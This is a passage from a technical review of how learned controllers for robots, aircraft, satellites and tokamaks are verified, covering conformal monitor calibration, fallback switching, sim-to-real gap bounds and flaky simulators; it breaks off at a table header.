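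With 99 calibration runs and ε = 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest calibration score. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is in the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

With 19 runs, k is 19 and the threshold is the highest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates its detectors this way. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee the 5% limit.

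Using the highest score from each run is important. *ConfGuard* (2026), which tests monitors for software that plans machine maintenance, compares calibration on separate stretches of time with calibration on whole histories. On machines that ran until they failed, calibrating on separate stretches produced 9.8% false alarms on average, against a target of 5%, while calibrating on whole histories met the target.

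#### The limits of the guarantee

The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. Even then, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A set with unusually low scores can give a threshold that is too strict. With 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate lies between 2% and 9% for about nine sets out of ten. With 19 runs, the clean-run formula gives a 95% upper limit of 14.6% on that rate.

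The 5% is also an average over conditions. Suppose 90% of flights take place by day and 10% at night. A monitor that raises false alarms on 1% of day flights and 41% of night flights has an overall rate of 5% and meets the guarantee. A pilot about to fly at night cannot take 5% as the chance of a false alarm on that flight.

If the engineer calibrates only on successful runs, the guarantee does not limit missed detections. Even randomly generated scores would meet the false-alarm target while catching only about 5% of failures. To limit missed detections, the engineer has to calibrate on failures, and the guarantee then covers only failures like those in the calibration set.

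### A monitor for test flights

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor calibrated on failures. The monitor is meant to signal a test pilot to abort a manoeuvre before the aircraft's sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. That acceleration is hard to predict because the aircraft's exact properties are uncertain, and one purpose of a test flight is to measure them.

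Feldman and colleagues ran their study entirely in simulation. The aircraft was a linear model with three states (sideslip angle, roll rate and yaw rate). For each run, a program drew the model's parameters at random from a known range. The simulated pilot then commanded the rudder one way for a second and the other way for a second. The team repeated this until they had 50 runs that broke the limit, and kept the safe runs too. As examples of danger, they used the measurements from 0.25 seconds before each unsafe run broke the limit.

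During a flight, the monitor repeats these steps:

1. It takes the last three sets of measurements, recorded 0.05 seconds apart.
2. A linear formula fitted to the safe runs predicts the measurements 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. It calculates the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest unsafe example and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means that the flight looks more like the unsafe runs.
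4. It alerts the pilot if the score is at or below the conformal threshold.

For a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 49th smallest of the 50 unsafe scores. With only 50 examples, the monitor can guarantee a miss rate below about 2% only by alerting all the time.

Feldman and colleagues fitted the monitor to ten separate sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 runs. Across a range of permitted miss rates, the measured miss rate, meaning the share of unsafe runs without an alert at least 0.25 seconds ahead, stayed below the permitted rate. The monitor raised no alert in most safe runs, and it raised fewer false alerts than most of the alternatives. It did not outperform a simpler score that used the predicted sideways acceleration directly. That score's miss rate went slightly above the permitted rate, which they attribute to the limited number of fits.

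These results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold. The test aircraft came from the same random distribution as the calibration aircraft and followed the same linear equations. The results would not cover a real aircraft with a parameter outside the assumed range or with behaviour that no linear model captures.

The guarantee also applies to a population of possible aircraft, while a test pilot flies only one. Because the parameters determine each run in the simulation, a monitor that misses the danger for one aircraft will miss it every time the pilot repeats the manoeuvre.

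A quarter of a second also gives a person very little time to notice an alert and respond. Feldman and colleagues did not simulate the pilot's response, so the study measures how often the alert comes 0.25 seconds early but not how often it would keep the aircraft within the limit.

### Monitors in conditions they were not calibrated for

Other groups have tested monitors on learned controllers in unfamiliar conditions, where the conformal guarantee no longer applies. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%. The measured false-alarm rate was 16%, about three times the mean target. The changed objects and positions probably explain much of the gap. They also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee.

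In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms whose controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tuned each monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate, then measured the rate on new runs. A simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress was tuned and tested on separate runs of the same basic tasks, and its false-alarm rates were 7.25% and 7.04% with two controllers. A monitor that reads the controller's internal signals was tested on tasks held out from its development, and its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5%.

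One remedy is to include changed conditions in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with extra objects, clutter and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate a monitor. It scored the monitors with F1, which is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The extra runs raised F1 for every controller tested, in simulation and on a real robot.

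But for one of the controllers on the real robot, adding perturbed runs only raised the monitor's score from 0.41 to 0.54. Declaring every run a failure would have scored 0.73, so the monitor was still not useful for that controller. Adding perturbed runs also only helps with changes that the designers thought to include. Hardware wear and sensor drift can cause other changes later, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out, so a threshold may need recalibration during a long deployment.

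### Handing control to a fallback

An alarm prevents a failure only if the system responds to it effectively. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks an unverified learned controller and switches to a simpler, trusted fallback when necessary. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not the learned controller, which they can retrain without repeating that verification.

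Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which the unverified controller was a human. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

#### Switching while recovery is still possible

The monitor must switch to the fallback before the machine leaves the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the fallback can still bring it to safety. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

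The one-state plant shows how early the monitor has to switch to the fallback. Suppose the fallback is the earlier u = −2x controller, which recovers from any x below 1, and the learned controller fails and commands +1, which pushes x upwards. If the monitor acts every 0.1 seconds, it must switch before x passes about 0.81, because otherwise x will be above 1 when it can next act.

If the handover takes another 0.1 seconds, the limit falls to 0.64. If the real machine also has a = 1.25 instead of 1, the fallback recovers only from below 0.8, and the monitor has to switch by 0.45. A monitor set to 0.81 using the original model would switch too late for the fallback to recover.

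In systems with more states, the monitor can simulate the fallback instead of using a fixed limit. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, describe the following procedure:

1. Predict the state after one more interval under the learned controller.
2. From there, simulate the fallback for a set time.
3. Check that the whole path is safe and ends in a state where the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as a car at a standstill.
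4. If it does, let the learned controller act for one interval. If not, switch to the fallback.

Each time the check passes, the machine has a complete safe plan. After the interval, the monitor looks for a new one. If it finds none, the machine follows the rest of the old plan, which the monitor has already checked. The machine therefore stays safe however badly the learned controller behaves, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the model, the measurements and the switch are correct.

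The method can also interrupt a controller that is operating safely. If a learned controller is about to steer round an obstacle and the fallback can only brake, the monitor will take over at the last point where braking still works, even if steering would have been safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the fallback's certified region of attraction limits how freely the learned controller can act. If engineers can certify only a small part of the true region, the fallback will take over more often than it needs to.

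For the F-16 system, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded from this that an automatic pull-up would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system stays off in some situations, such as during landing, at very low speed or when a part it depends on has failed.

#### Alarms that come too late

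An anomaly alarm may come after recovery has become impossible, because it is not tied to the recoverable set. To measure how often robots could still recover, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues returned the simulator to saved moments in failed runs and tried again from there. They counted a moment as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

For one controller, only 14 of 66 failed runs had a moment from which continuing would have met this standard. When the robot could also pause, let go of the object and pull back before continuing, 34 runs had such a moment. In some other settings, the same recovery movement made success less likely. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the response to it as well as on the monitor.

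In failures where simply continuing could still have worked, every monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the cases it detected, partly because the chance to recover often ended early in the run. With one of the two controllers, an alarm at a random time would have been late about 73% of the time.

They also calculated whether it was worth stopping the robot and starting again after an alarm. In their model, stopping a failing run early saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones. Even with a monitor that recognised every failure immediately, stopping would be worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs.

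Those limits are specific to the experiment. All the failures were robots running out of time, so stopping early saved only time. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

### Scoring a check on faults its designers imagined

Most evaluations use faults that the designers created, so a good score may show only that the check detects those faults. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) reports that its monitor caught 93.84% of anomalies in a simulator, with 2.33% false positives. The six types of anomaly included engine failures, sensor failures and heavy wind. If the designers had added a seventh type that the monitor never detected, and weighted all types equally, the average would have been about 80%. Neither figure predicts how the monitor would perform in service, because nobody knows how often each type occurs or which types are missing.

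A monitor can also learn to detect a feature of the test setup instead of the fault. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' data, every failed run lasted the full 220 steps and every successful run ended sooner. A score that only counted steps therefore separated the two groups perfectly, although it could not have predicted any failure.

Testing a monitor on a type of fault left out of its training gives a more realistic result. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a monitor on a robot controller's internal signals while a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. They measured how often the monitor scored a moment shortly before a failure higher than another moment in a failed run, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The monitor did so 97% of the time with the rectangle, but only 69% when they shifted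 the image instead.

Even the 69% may be too high, because the training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions. A third change, to the image's colours, caused no failures, so it could not test the monitor.

Unplanned faults are better evidence than planned ones. In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses a general sign of approaching instability. As a control loop nears instability, it recovers more slowly from each small disturbance, so successive measurements become more alike. The monitor tracks this similarity in the rotor speeds.

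The monitor was tuned on a small drone that lost control during a deliberate, very fast spin. It was then applied to two other drones that had suddenly shot upwards out of control during test flights. These two drones had designed controllers, and vibration and gusts caused their failures. The monitor caught all eight failures. It also raised a false alarm in one of 13 normal flights on one drone, and in the only normal flight on the other.

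Van Beers and colleagues used each drone's own normal flights as a reference, and for one of the two drones they also changed how the monitor processed the signals. The type of failure was still new to the monitor, which makes this a stronger test than most. The monitor missed none of the eight failures, but by the clean-run formula its miss rate could still be as high as 31%. The method works only for failures that build up gradually, so it would give no warning of a collision or a sudden part failure.

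## Comparing simulation with hardware

Simulated results apply to a real machine only as far as the simulator behaves like the machine. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulation predicts and what the hardware does under matched conditions. Engineers can measure this gap and sometimes use the measurement to turn a simulated result into a claim about hardware.

### Where the gap comes from

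The most familiar cause of a mismatch between simulation and hardware is a wrong number in the plant model, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. In the one-state plant x' = ax + u, an error of 0.25 in a shrank the region of attraction from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.8.

Some gaps come from effects that the model leaves out. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, tested a four-legged robot that could not hold its top commanded speed in the lab, probably because its voltage fell as the battery discharged. Adjusting mass or friction will not reproduce this effect in a simulator that does not model the battery.

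Sensor errors and delays matter because they are part of the feedback loop. Suppose the sensor in the one-state plant (with a = 1) reads 0.1 too high. The controller then commands u = −2(x + 0.1), so x' = −x − 0.2 and the machine settles at −0.2, an error twice the sensor's. The same loop remains stable only if the delay is below about 0.6 seconds. A campaign that models no delay will give the same passing result whether the real delay is 0.1 or 0.7 seconds, but at 0.7 seconds the machine never settles.

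Contact is hard to simulate because the forces change abruptly. A robot's foot carries no load just above the ground and much of the robot's weight a few milliseconds later. A small error in the simulated friction can also change whether the foot grips or slips. When Akella and colleagues took their robot outside onto grass, sand and a ramp, all its failures involved slipping. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that lighting and surface textures add to the gap between simulation and hardware for robots that use cameras.

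The simulator can also simply be wrong, as in the J-turn campaign, where the simulated tyres produced more force than real tyres can.

### Runs that do not repeat

In some simulators, the same test can give different results when run twice, and software engineers call such a test flaky. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured this in two widely used driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, using five combinations of simulator and driving software. The pass-or-fail verdict changed between reruns in 1% to 74% of tests, depending on the combination and the requirement. Tests of lane keeping alone were the most repeatable.

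In one example, the car avoids a bicycle on one run and hits it on another, and both runs look realistic. In a second example, the car usually drives normally, but on one rerun it leaves the road for no apparent reason, enters a parking lot and crashes into a building.

Timing is a common cause of differences between repeated runs. The physics, camera images and driving software often run as separate programs, and if the computer is busy, a command may reach the simulated car one step later than in an earlier run. More detailed simulators have more such parts. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in the simpler MetaDrive.

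Random variation is acceptable in itself, since real traffic varies too, but this variation depends on the test computer. A failure probability estimated from the runs therefore partly reflects the computer used. The variation also undermines methods that need exact repeats, such as Lee and colleagues' search, which represented each run by a list of random seeds.

Flaky tests can also hide failures. If a scenario fails on 20% of reruns, a campaign that runs it once will miss the failure 80% of the time, and one that runs it five times will still miss it 33% of the time. When Amini and colleagues ran each test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. Some of that increase comes simply from doing more runs.

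*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and left them out of its dataset. Discarding flaky tests makes the data cleaner, but it may also remove near misses, because a test near the pass-or-fail limit is more likely to flip between runs than one far from it.

### The same scenario in two simulators

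Two simulators can also disagree with each other. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. The simple simulators used simplified equations for the car's motion, while the detailed ones modelled the physics of its body and, for one of the two driving systems, the data from its laser sensor. The simulators' verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

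Those figures overstate how well the simulators agree, because nearly all the matches were passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Calculations from the study's precision and recall figures show that two unrelated simulators with the same failure rates would have matched about 78% and 67% of the time by chance. The simple simulator's verdict was therefore almost useless for predicting the detailed one's in these scenarios.

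Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulator's main error was missing failures that occurred in the detailed one, but their precision and recall figures imply that it more often produced failures that did not occur there. Whichever is correct, at most about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other.

One approach is to train a program to predict when a simple simulator and a detailed one will agree, and to use the detailed one only when they probably won't. In the same amount of time, this approach found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. It is good at finding failures, but its passes are weak evidence. When a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator was rerun in the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test.

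*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats agreement between simulators as a sign that a failure is reliable. This helps filter out failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but two simulators can share a mistake.

A failure that Sorokin and colleagues call validated has occurred in the detailed simulator, not on a road. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) has a similar limit. It calculates how the gap varies with the state and the command, but that gap is between a mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator. A controller designed with that gap in mind should work on hardware if the simulator closely resembles the real world, but that resemblance still needs to be checked.

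### Why test set-ups do not form a ladder

Engineers usually replace the simulated parts of a system with real ones in stages. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) describes four set-ups, all with a simulated plant:

- Model in the loop: the controller is still a model and calculates in floating-point numbers.
- Software in the loop: the control software runs in the simulation, using the fixed-point numbers of the final processor.
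- Processor in the loop: the compiled code runs on the final processor.
- Hardware in the loop: the code runs on the complete control unit, with its drivers, operating system and communications, in real time.

Mandrioli compared the common set-ups and found evidence against the usual view that model, software and hardware set-ups form a hierarchy of increasing fidelity. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) presents them this way. The usual view suggests that passing the hardware tests makes the model and software tests redundant.

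Moving from software-in-the-loop to hardware-in-the-loop testing makes the computer more realistic, but not the plant. Suppose simulating the vibration of an aircraft's wing takes ten seconds of computing for each second of flight. A software-in-the-loop test can run overnight and reveal that the controller makes the vibration worse. A hardware-in-the-loop test has to run in real time, so its plant model may leave the vibration out. But it can reveal that a sensor message sometimes arrives late, which the overnight test cannot.

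The simpler set-ups also help engineers find the cause of a failure. Mandrioli notes that a self-driving car might fail because of its planning algorithm, the code that implements it or the shape of the car, and that feedback makes these causes hard to tell apart. If the software fails on the final processor but not on an ordinary computer, the engineer can check the compiler and the processor first.

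### From a simulated margin to a real one

To make a claim about the machine itself, engineers can run the same tests in simulation and on hardware and compare the robustness values. Let ρ_sim and ρ_hw be the two values for one test, and let g be the size of the difference between them. Then

ρ_hw ≥ ρ_sim − g

Suppose that ρ_sim is at least 0.3 with probability 1 − δ₁, and that g is at most 0.2 with probability 1 − δ₂. The hardware value can fall below 0.1 only if the simulated value is below 0.3 or the gap is above 0.2. The probability that at least one of these happens is no more than δ₁ + δ₂, so

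P(ρ_hw ≥ 0.1) ≥ 1 − δ₁ − δ₂

This holds even if large gaps tend to occur in the same tests as low simulated values.

Suppose 3,000 random simulated runs all have a robustness value of at least 0.3, and 60 random tests, each run both in simulation and on hardware, all have a gap of at most 0.2. By the clean-run formula, δ₁ is 0.1% and δ₂ is 4.9%, so the hardware value is at least 0.1 in at least 95.0% of tests. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90%. Another three million simulated runs would raise the 95.0% only to 95.1%, because nearly all of the remaining 5.0% comes from δ₂, which depends on the 60 hardware runs.

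The calculation is valid only if both probabilities describe the same tests, with the same controller, specification and mix of conditions. A gap measured on a dry floor does not apply to a wet one, and one measured with a cautious controller does not apply to an aggressive controller, which takes the machine into states where the model may be much less accurate.

If engineers meet these conditions strictly, the 60 hardware runs are a random sample of the tests they want to know about. If all 60 had a robustness value of at least 0.1, the clean-run formula alone would show with 95% confidence that this holds in at least 95.1% of tests, which is a slightly stronger claim than the one that uses the simulator. Simulation adds most when engineers can reuse a measured gap for a new controller or an obstacle course they have not built, but they then need a reason to believe the gap stays the same.

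#### A walking robot in four places

Akella and colleagues applied this kind of bound to their four-legged robot. The robot received a command to walk at a speed from 0.2 m/s backwards to 0.3 m/s forwards. The specification required it not to overshoot the commanded speed by more than a set amount in the first half-second, and then to stay close to that speed for a second.

They searched for the command with the lowest robustness value in simulation and, separately, for the command with the largest gap between simulation and hardware. The lowest simulated value was 0.014. The largest gap was 0.105 in the lab and 0.127 on a ramp of about 4°, where the robot had to walk backwards. In the lab, the hardware value should therefore be no lower than 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. The worst lab run scored −0.0454, which is consistent with the bound.

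They write that the theorem led them to expect the robot to fail, but a negative lower bound does not imply failure. With a gap of 0.105, more than seven times the simulated margin, the lowest hardware value could be anywhere from −0.091 to 0.119, so the calculation cannot determine whether the robot would fail. The evidence of failure came from running the robot.

The theorem also bounds only the average result for each command, so single runs can be worse than the bound. It assumes that results change smoothly from one command to the next, which is reasonable for a speed error but less so for a foot that suddenly slips.

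#### Measuring the gap one step at a time

In another paper, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, tried to measure a gap that engineers could reuse. They proceeded as follows:

1. Send the robot to a random position, give it a random command and record where it is one time step later.
2. Compare this with the prediction of a simple model, and repeat. The largest error is the gap.
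3. Simulate the controller on the simple model, adding a random error of up to that size at every step.
4. Adjust the controller until it passes, then run it on hardware.

For small wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198 between simulation and hardware, combining position in metres with heading in radians. By the clean-run formula, at least 99.5% of single steps have a smaller error, with 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot, 100 samples lowered that percentage to 97%. The controllers had to avoid obstacles and reach a goal, and 300 simulated runs of each supported a success rate of at least 99%. On hardware, the wheeled robots then succeeded in all 40 runs and the four-legged robot in all 10.

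The hardware runs alone show only that the failure probabilities are below about 7% and 26%. The stronger 99% figure depends on the gap, and that part of the argument has two weak points.

The 99.5% applies to a single step, while a run has up to 200. If larger errors occurred independently on 0.5% of steps, about 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one. The simulation also draws each error at random, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. A real robot with a worn wheel might pull to the left at every step, and its errors would add up. Every step could be within the measured gap and the whole path could still be unlike any in the simulation. The method is a sensible way to make a simulation harsher, but it does not give a failure probability for the hardware.

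### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues use simulation for a more modest purpose, which is to estimate a robot's average score with fewer hardware trials. They run some tests both in simulation and on the robot, run many more in simulation only, and combine the results:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If the simulated runs average 0.70 and the real robot scores 0.08 lower on average in the paired tests, the estimate is 0.62. Subtracting the average difference removes the simulator's bias, however large, but a poor simulator can still make the estimate imprecise.

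Whether simulation helps depends on how well it predicts individual results. If real and simulated scores have the same variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real scores. When r is below 0.5, the difference is noisier than the real scores alone, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator.

The experiments fit this rule. A robot arm had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and earned partial credit for partial success. The team tested one controller, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, on about 120 different objects. The correlation between its real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Adding simulation saved over 25% of the hardware trials needed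 for the same precision.

For a second controller, the team also varied the object's starting position. With four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of hardware trials. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. The simulated results showed that one position was harder than the others, but they did not predict which tests the robot would do badly on among the three easier positions. The robot, controller and simulator were the same in both cases, so a correlation measured on one set of tests can't be assumed to hold for another.

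Extra simulation also stops helping fairly soon. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the main version of the method got almost all of the benefit from the first 5,000. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

The guarantee requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones. No large collection of matched real and simulated objects exists, so the team filtered a separate library of 3D models for similar objects. The guarantee therefore holds only approximately in these experiments.

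For safety, the main limitation is that the method estimates an average, and a controller with a high average score can still occasionally fail dangerously. The team could score each run as 1 for safe and 0 for a crash, but 60 real runs without a crash would still be consistent with a crash rate of about 5%, however many simulated runs they added.

In driving tests, too, some results transfer from simulation to hardware and others don't. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares a small physical self-driving car with its digital twin, a simulation built to match it closely. Important differences remained, but the outcome transferred in some test configurations, and in others the controller's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what the real car would do. A team that knows which configurations these are can use its track time for the rest.

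### A verified policy without a measured gap

In August 2026, Curcio and colleagues reported that controllers for a pole-balancing cart and a four-rotor drone passed a statistical check in simulation and then worked on hardware.

The researchers start with a region of states that a calculation certifies for a simple linear controller. They train a neural network on runs that start there, then test it on new random runs. The network passes if 459 runs all finish without a violation, which by the clean-run formula bounds the probability of a violation at 1% with 99% confidence. If any runs fail, the researchers add them to the training set and start the test again. Once the network passes, they enlarge the region slightly and repeat the process until they can't enlarge it further.

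The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the certified region for the cart and 224 times for the drone. The cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve, so both final regions were about 1.57 times as wide as the certified ones in each direction. The comparison also favours the new method, because a region that allows up to 1% violations is easier to enlarge than one that requires a proof.

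On the real cart, a controller trained with added sensor and command noise settled within 86 time steps (under two seconds) in all six test conditions, including three with a powerful fan blowing at the cart. A version trained without noise took 699 to 1,000 steps. When the real drone flew a course of waypoints in a cage, both neural controllers handled the fan, but the linear controller failed.

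These are good results, but the statistical guarantee covers only the simulator. Curcio and colleagues did not measure a gap, so there is no δ₂ to put into the transfer bound. In their own tests, passing a check did not ensure that a controller would work outside the simulator it was tested in. Controllers from the first stage of training had passed the same kind of check on the smaller region, but one of them could not stabilise the cart, and neither of the two for the drone completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator.

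Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer and can serve as a measure of readiness. This is plausible because a controller with more room to recover can tolerate more model error. But the later controllers had also trained for longer, and with two machines it is hard to tell whether the size of the region or the extra training explains the result.

The detailed simulator did not reliably predict performance on hardware either, although the drone's manufacturer had supplied it and set it up to resemble the real drone. All three final controllers performed about equally well in the simulator, but on the real drone the linear controller was slower even without the fan.

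### Domain randomisation

Many developers try to prepare a controller during training for the gap between simulation and hardware. In domain randomisation, the training program draws quantities such as mass, friction and delay from chosen ranges for each simulator run. The controller cannot rely on one exact value, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the range. This can help on hardware, as Naik and colleagues' tests on wet vinyl suggested.

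But the developer chooses the ranges, and nothing in the method ensures that they include the real machine. Suppose a team trains a controller for the one-state plant with a between 0.8 and 1.2. This exposes the controller to more plants, but a real plant with a = 1.25 is still outside the range. If the real machine also has a delay that the simulator lacks, no range of a will cover that machine, because the simulator has no delay to vary.

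Widening the ranges as far as possible does not solve the problem, because it adds cases that are unsolvable. With a = 2.5, a start at x = 0.5 gives x' = 1.25 + u, and the actuator can push back with at most 1, so no controller can recover. Curcio and colleagues warn that such cases can make training less stable and the final controller worse.

A trained controller can still fail within the chosen ranges, because training usually rewards good average performance, which is possible even if the controller fails in a few combinations of conditions. Curcio and colleagues compared their method with four controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning with domain randomisation. All four failed the statistical check, with violations in 2.6% to 54% of simulated runs. The comparison does not show that randomisation caused the failures, because the new method also used roughly 600 times as many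 processor-core hours on the cart and 1,400 times as many on the drone.

A tester can also randomise the plant during a campaign, and the clean-run formula then applies to the mixture of simulated plants. As with the flight-test monitor, the result describes a population rather than the customer's one real machine. If that machine lies outside the mixture, the result does not apply to it.

To turn a range into a bound, engineers have to measure the parameter on the hardware and then prove that the controller works for every value consistent with the measurement, as the earlier proof did for every a up to 1.25. They would still have to model and measure the missing delay.

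## Records from controllers in service

In most of the hardware tests so far, the team could stop the machine, repair it and try again. Other teams have taken controllers from simulation to a satellite, a fusion experiment, a fighter jet and the Moon, where a failure can have much worse consequences. Their reports describe what they simulated and what happened instead.

### A learned controller in orbit

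*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first orbital tests of a learned controller for a satellite's orientation. The tests ran on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built and launched in January 2025. Once a second, a small neural network takes in measurements such as the orientation error and the rotation rate, and sets the torque of three reaction wheels. These are motor-driven flywheels, and when one speeds up, the satellite turns the other way.

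The network learned entirely in simulation. Its last round of training covered a billion simulated seconds, or about 32 years. The simulator varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% and its initial rotation by up to 5° per second on each axis. It also added sensor noise based on measurements of a duplicate unit in a vacuum chamber.

In orbit, a separate program called the Safety Cage compared wheel speeds, rotation rates and other data with fixed limits. If the satellite had turned faster than 20° per second, for example, the program would have switched the controller off and left the satellite to drift. Drifting is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels supply enough power even while it tumbles. The operators also limited each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes, and the Safety Cage never triggered.

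In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the controller brought the satellite within 1° of its target on every axis after 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The team then trained the network further to respect tighter safety limits. On 17 December, this final version made the same turn six times in a row. The satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle within 1° in orbit, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. Under a one-minute settling requirement, all six turns would have passed in simulation, but four would have failed in orbit.

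The reaction wheels probably caused much of the delay. Near zero speed, they sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds and then jumped. They could also take up to 20 seconds to respond after the operators switched them on. The simulator included neither fault. The team knew before launch that the wheels were unreliable at low speed, so a campaign with sticking wheels could plausibly have predicted the slower turns. Djebko and colleagues chose not to add the faults to the simulator afterwards because they wanted to see whether the controller could cope with conditions it had not been trained on, and it did, though more slowly.

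The pointing accuracy is less certain than the settling times. The team calculated the satellite's orientation only by adding up the same gyroscope readings the controller used. If the gyroscope reads 0.02° per second when the satellite is still, a typical error for one axis in the training simulator, the controller will turn the satellite by 1.2° a minute while the recorded error stays near zero. Djebko and colleagues call their figures conservative because the figures include sensor noise and bias, but a steady bias would hide a real error instead of adding to the recorded one.

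InnoCube's designed controller met the 1° standard in only 5 of 13 turns. This is weak evidence that learned controllers work better, because the mission needed pointing accurate only to within 17° and the designers did not aim for high performance.

Djebko and colleagues describe 15 turns by the final controller in detail, and all settled. By the clean-run formula, its failure probability could still be as high as 18%, and the true bound is looser because 13 of the turns came from two sessions. Small disturbances also gradually speed up the wheels, and the team trained a second network to slow them using magnetic coils. This takes more than 2,000 seconds, which exceeds the 15-minute limit, so the team has not yet tested that network in orbit.

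### Fusion plasmas

Learned control of fusion plasmas has a longer history, although each run lasts only a second or two. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to send commands 10,000 times a second to all 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne.

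The researchers generally trained each network for one to three days on 5,000 parallel copies of a simulator. The simulator varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution within ranges taken from earlier experiments, and included measured delays and sensor noise. They ended or penalised training runs that entered states they knew the simulator represented poorly, so the controller learned to stay where the simulator was reliable.

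On the real machine, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed over to the network. In the main demonstration, the network controlled the plasma for about 0.9 seconds while changing its current, height and shape. The average error was 0.75 cm in the plasma's outline and 0.62 kiloamperes in its current, against goals of 2 cm and 5 kiloamperes. The researchers did not adjust the network on the machine beforehand. In another run, a network held two separate plasmas in the chamber for 0.2 seconds.

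Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers are not guaranteed to prevent disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes control and can damage the machine. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown system.

#### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

The following year, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, published simulated and real results side by side. In one task, the controller had to hold a simple plasma shape for a second. The table gives the average error in the outline:

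| Controller | Simulation | TCV |
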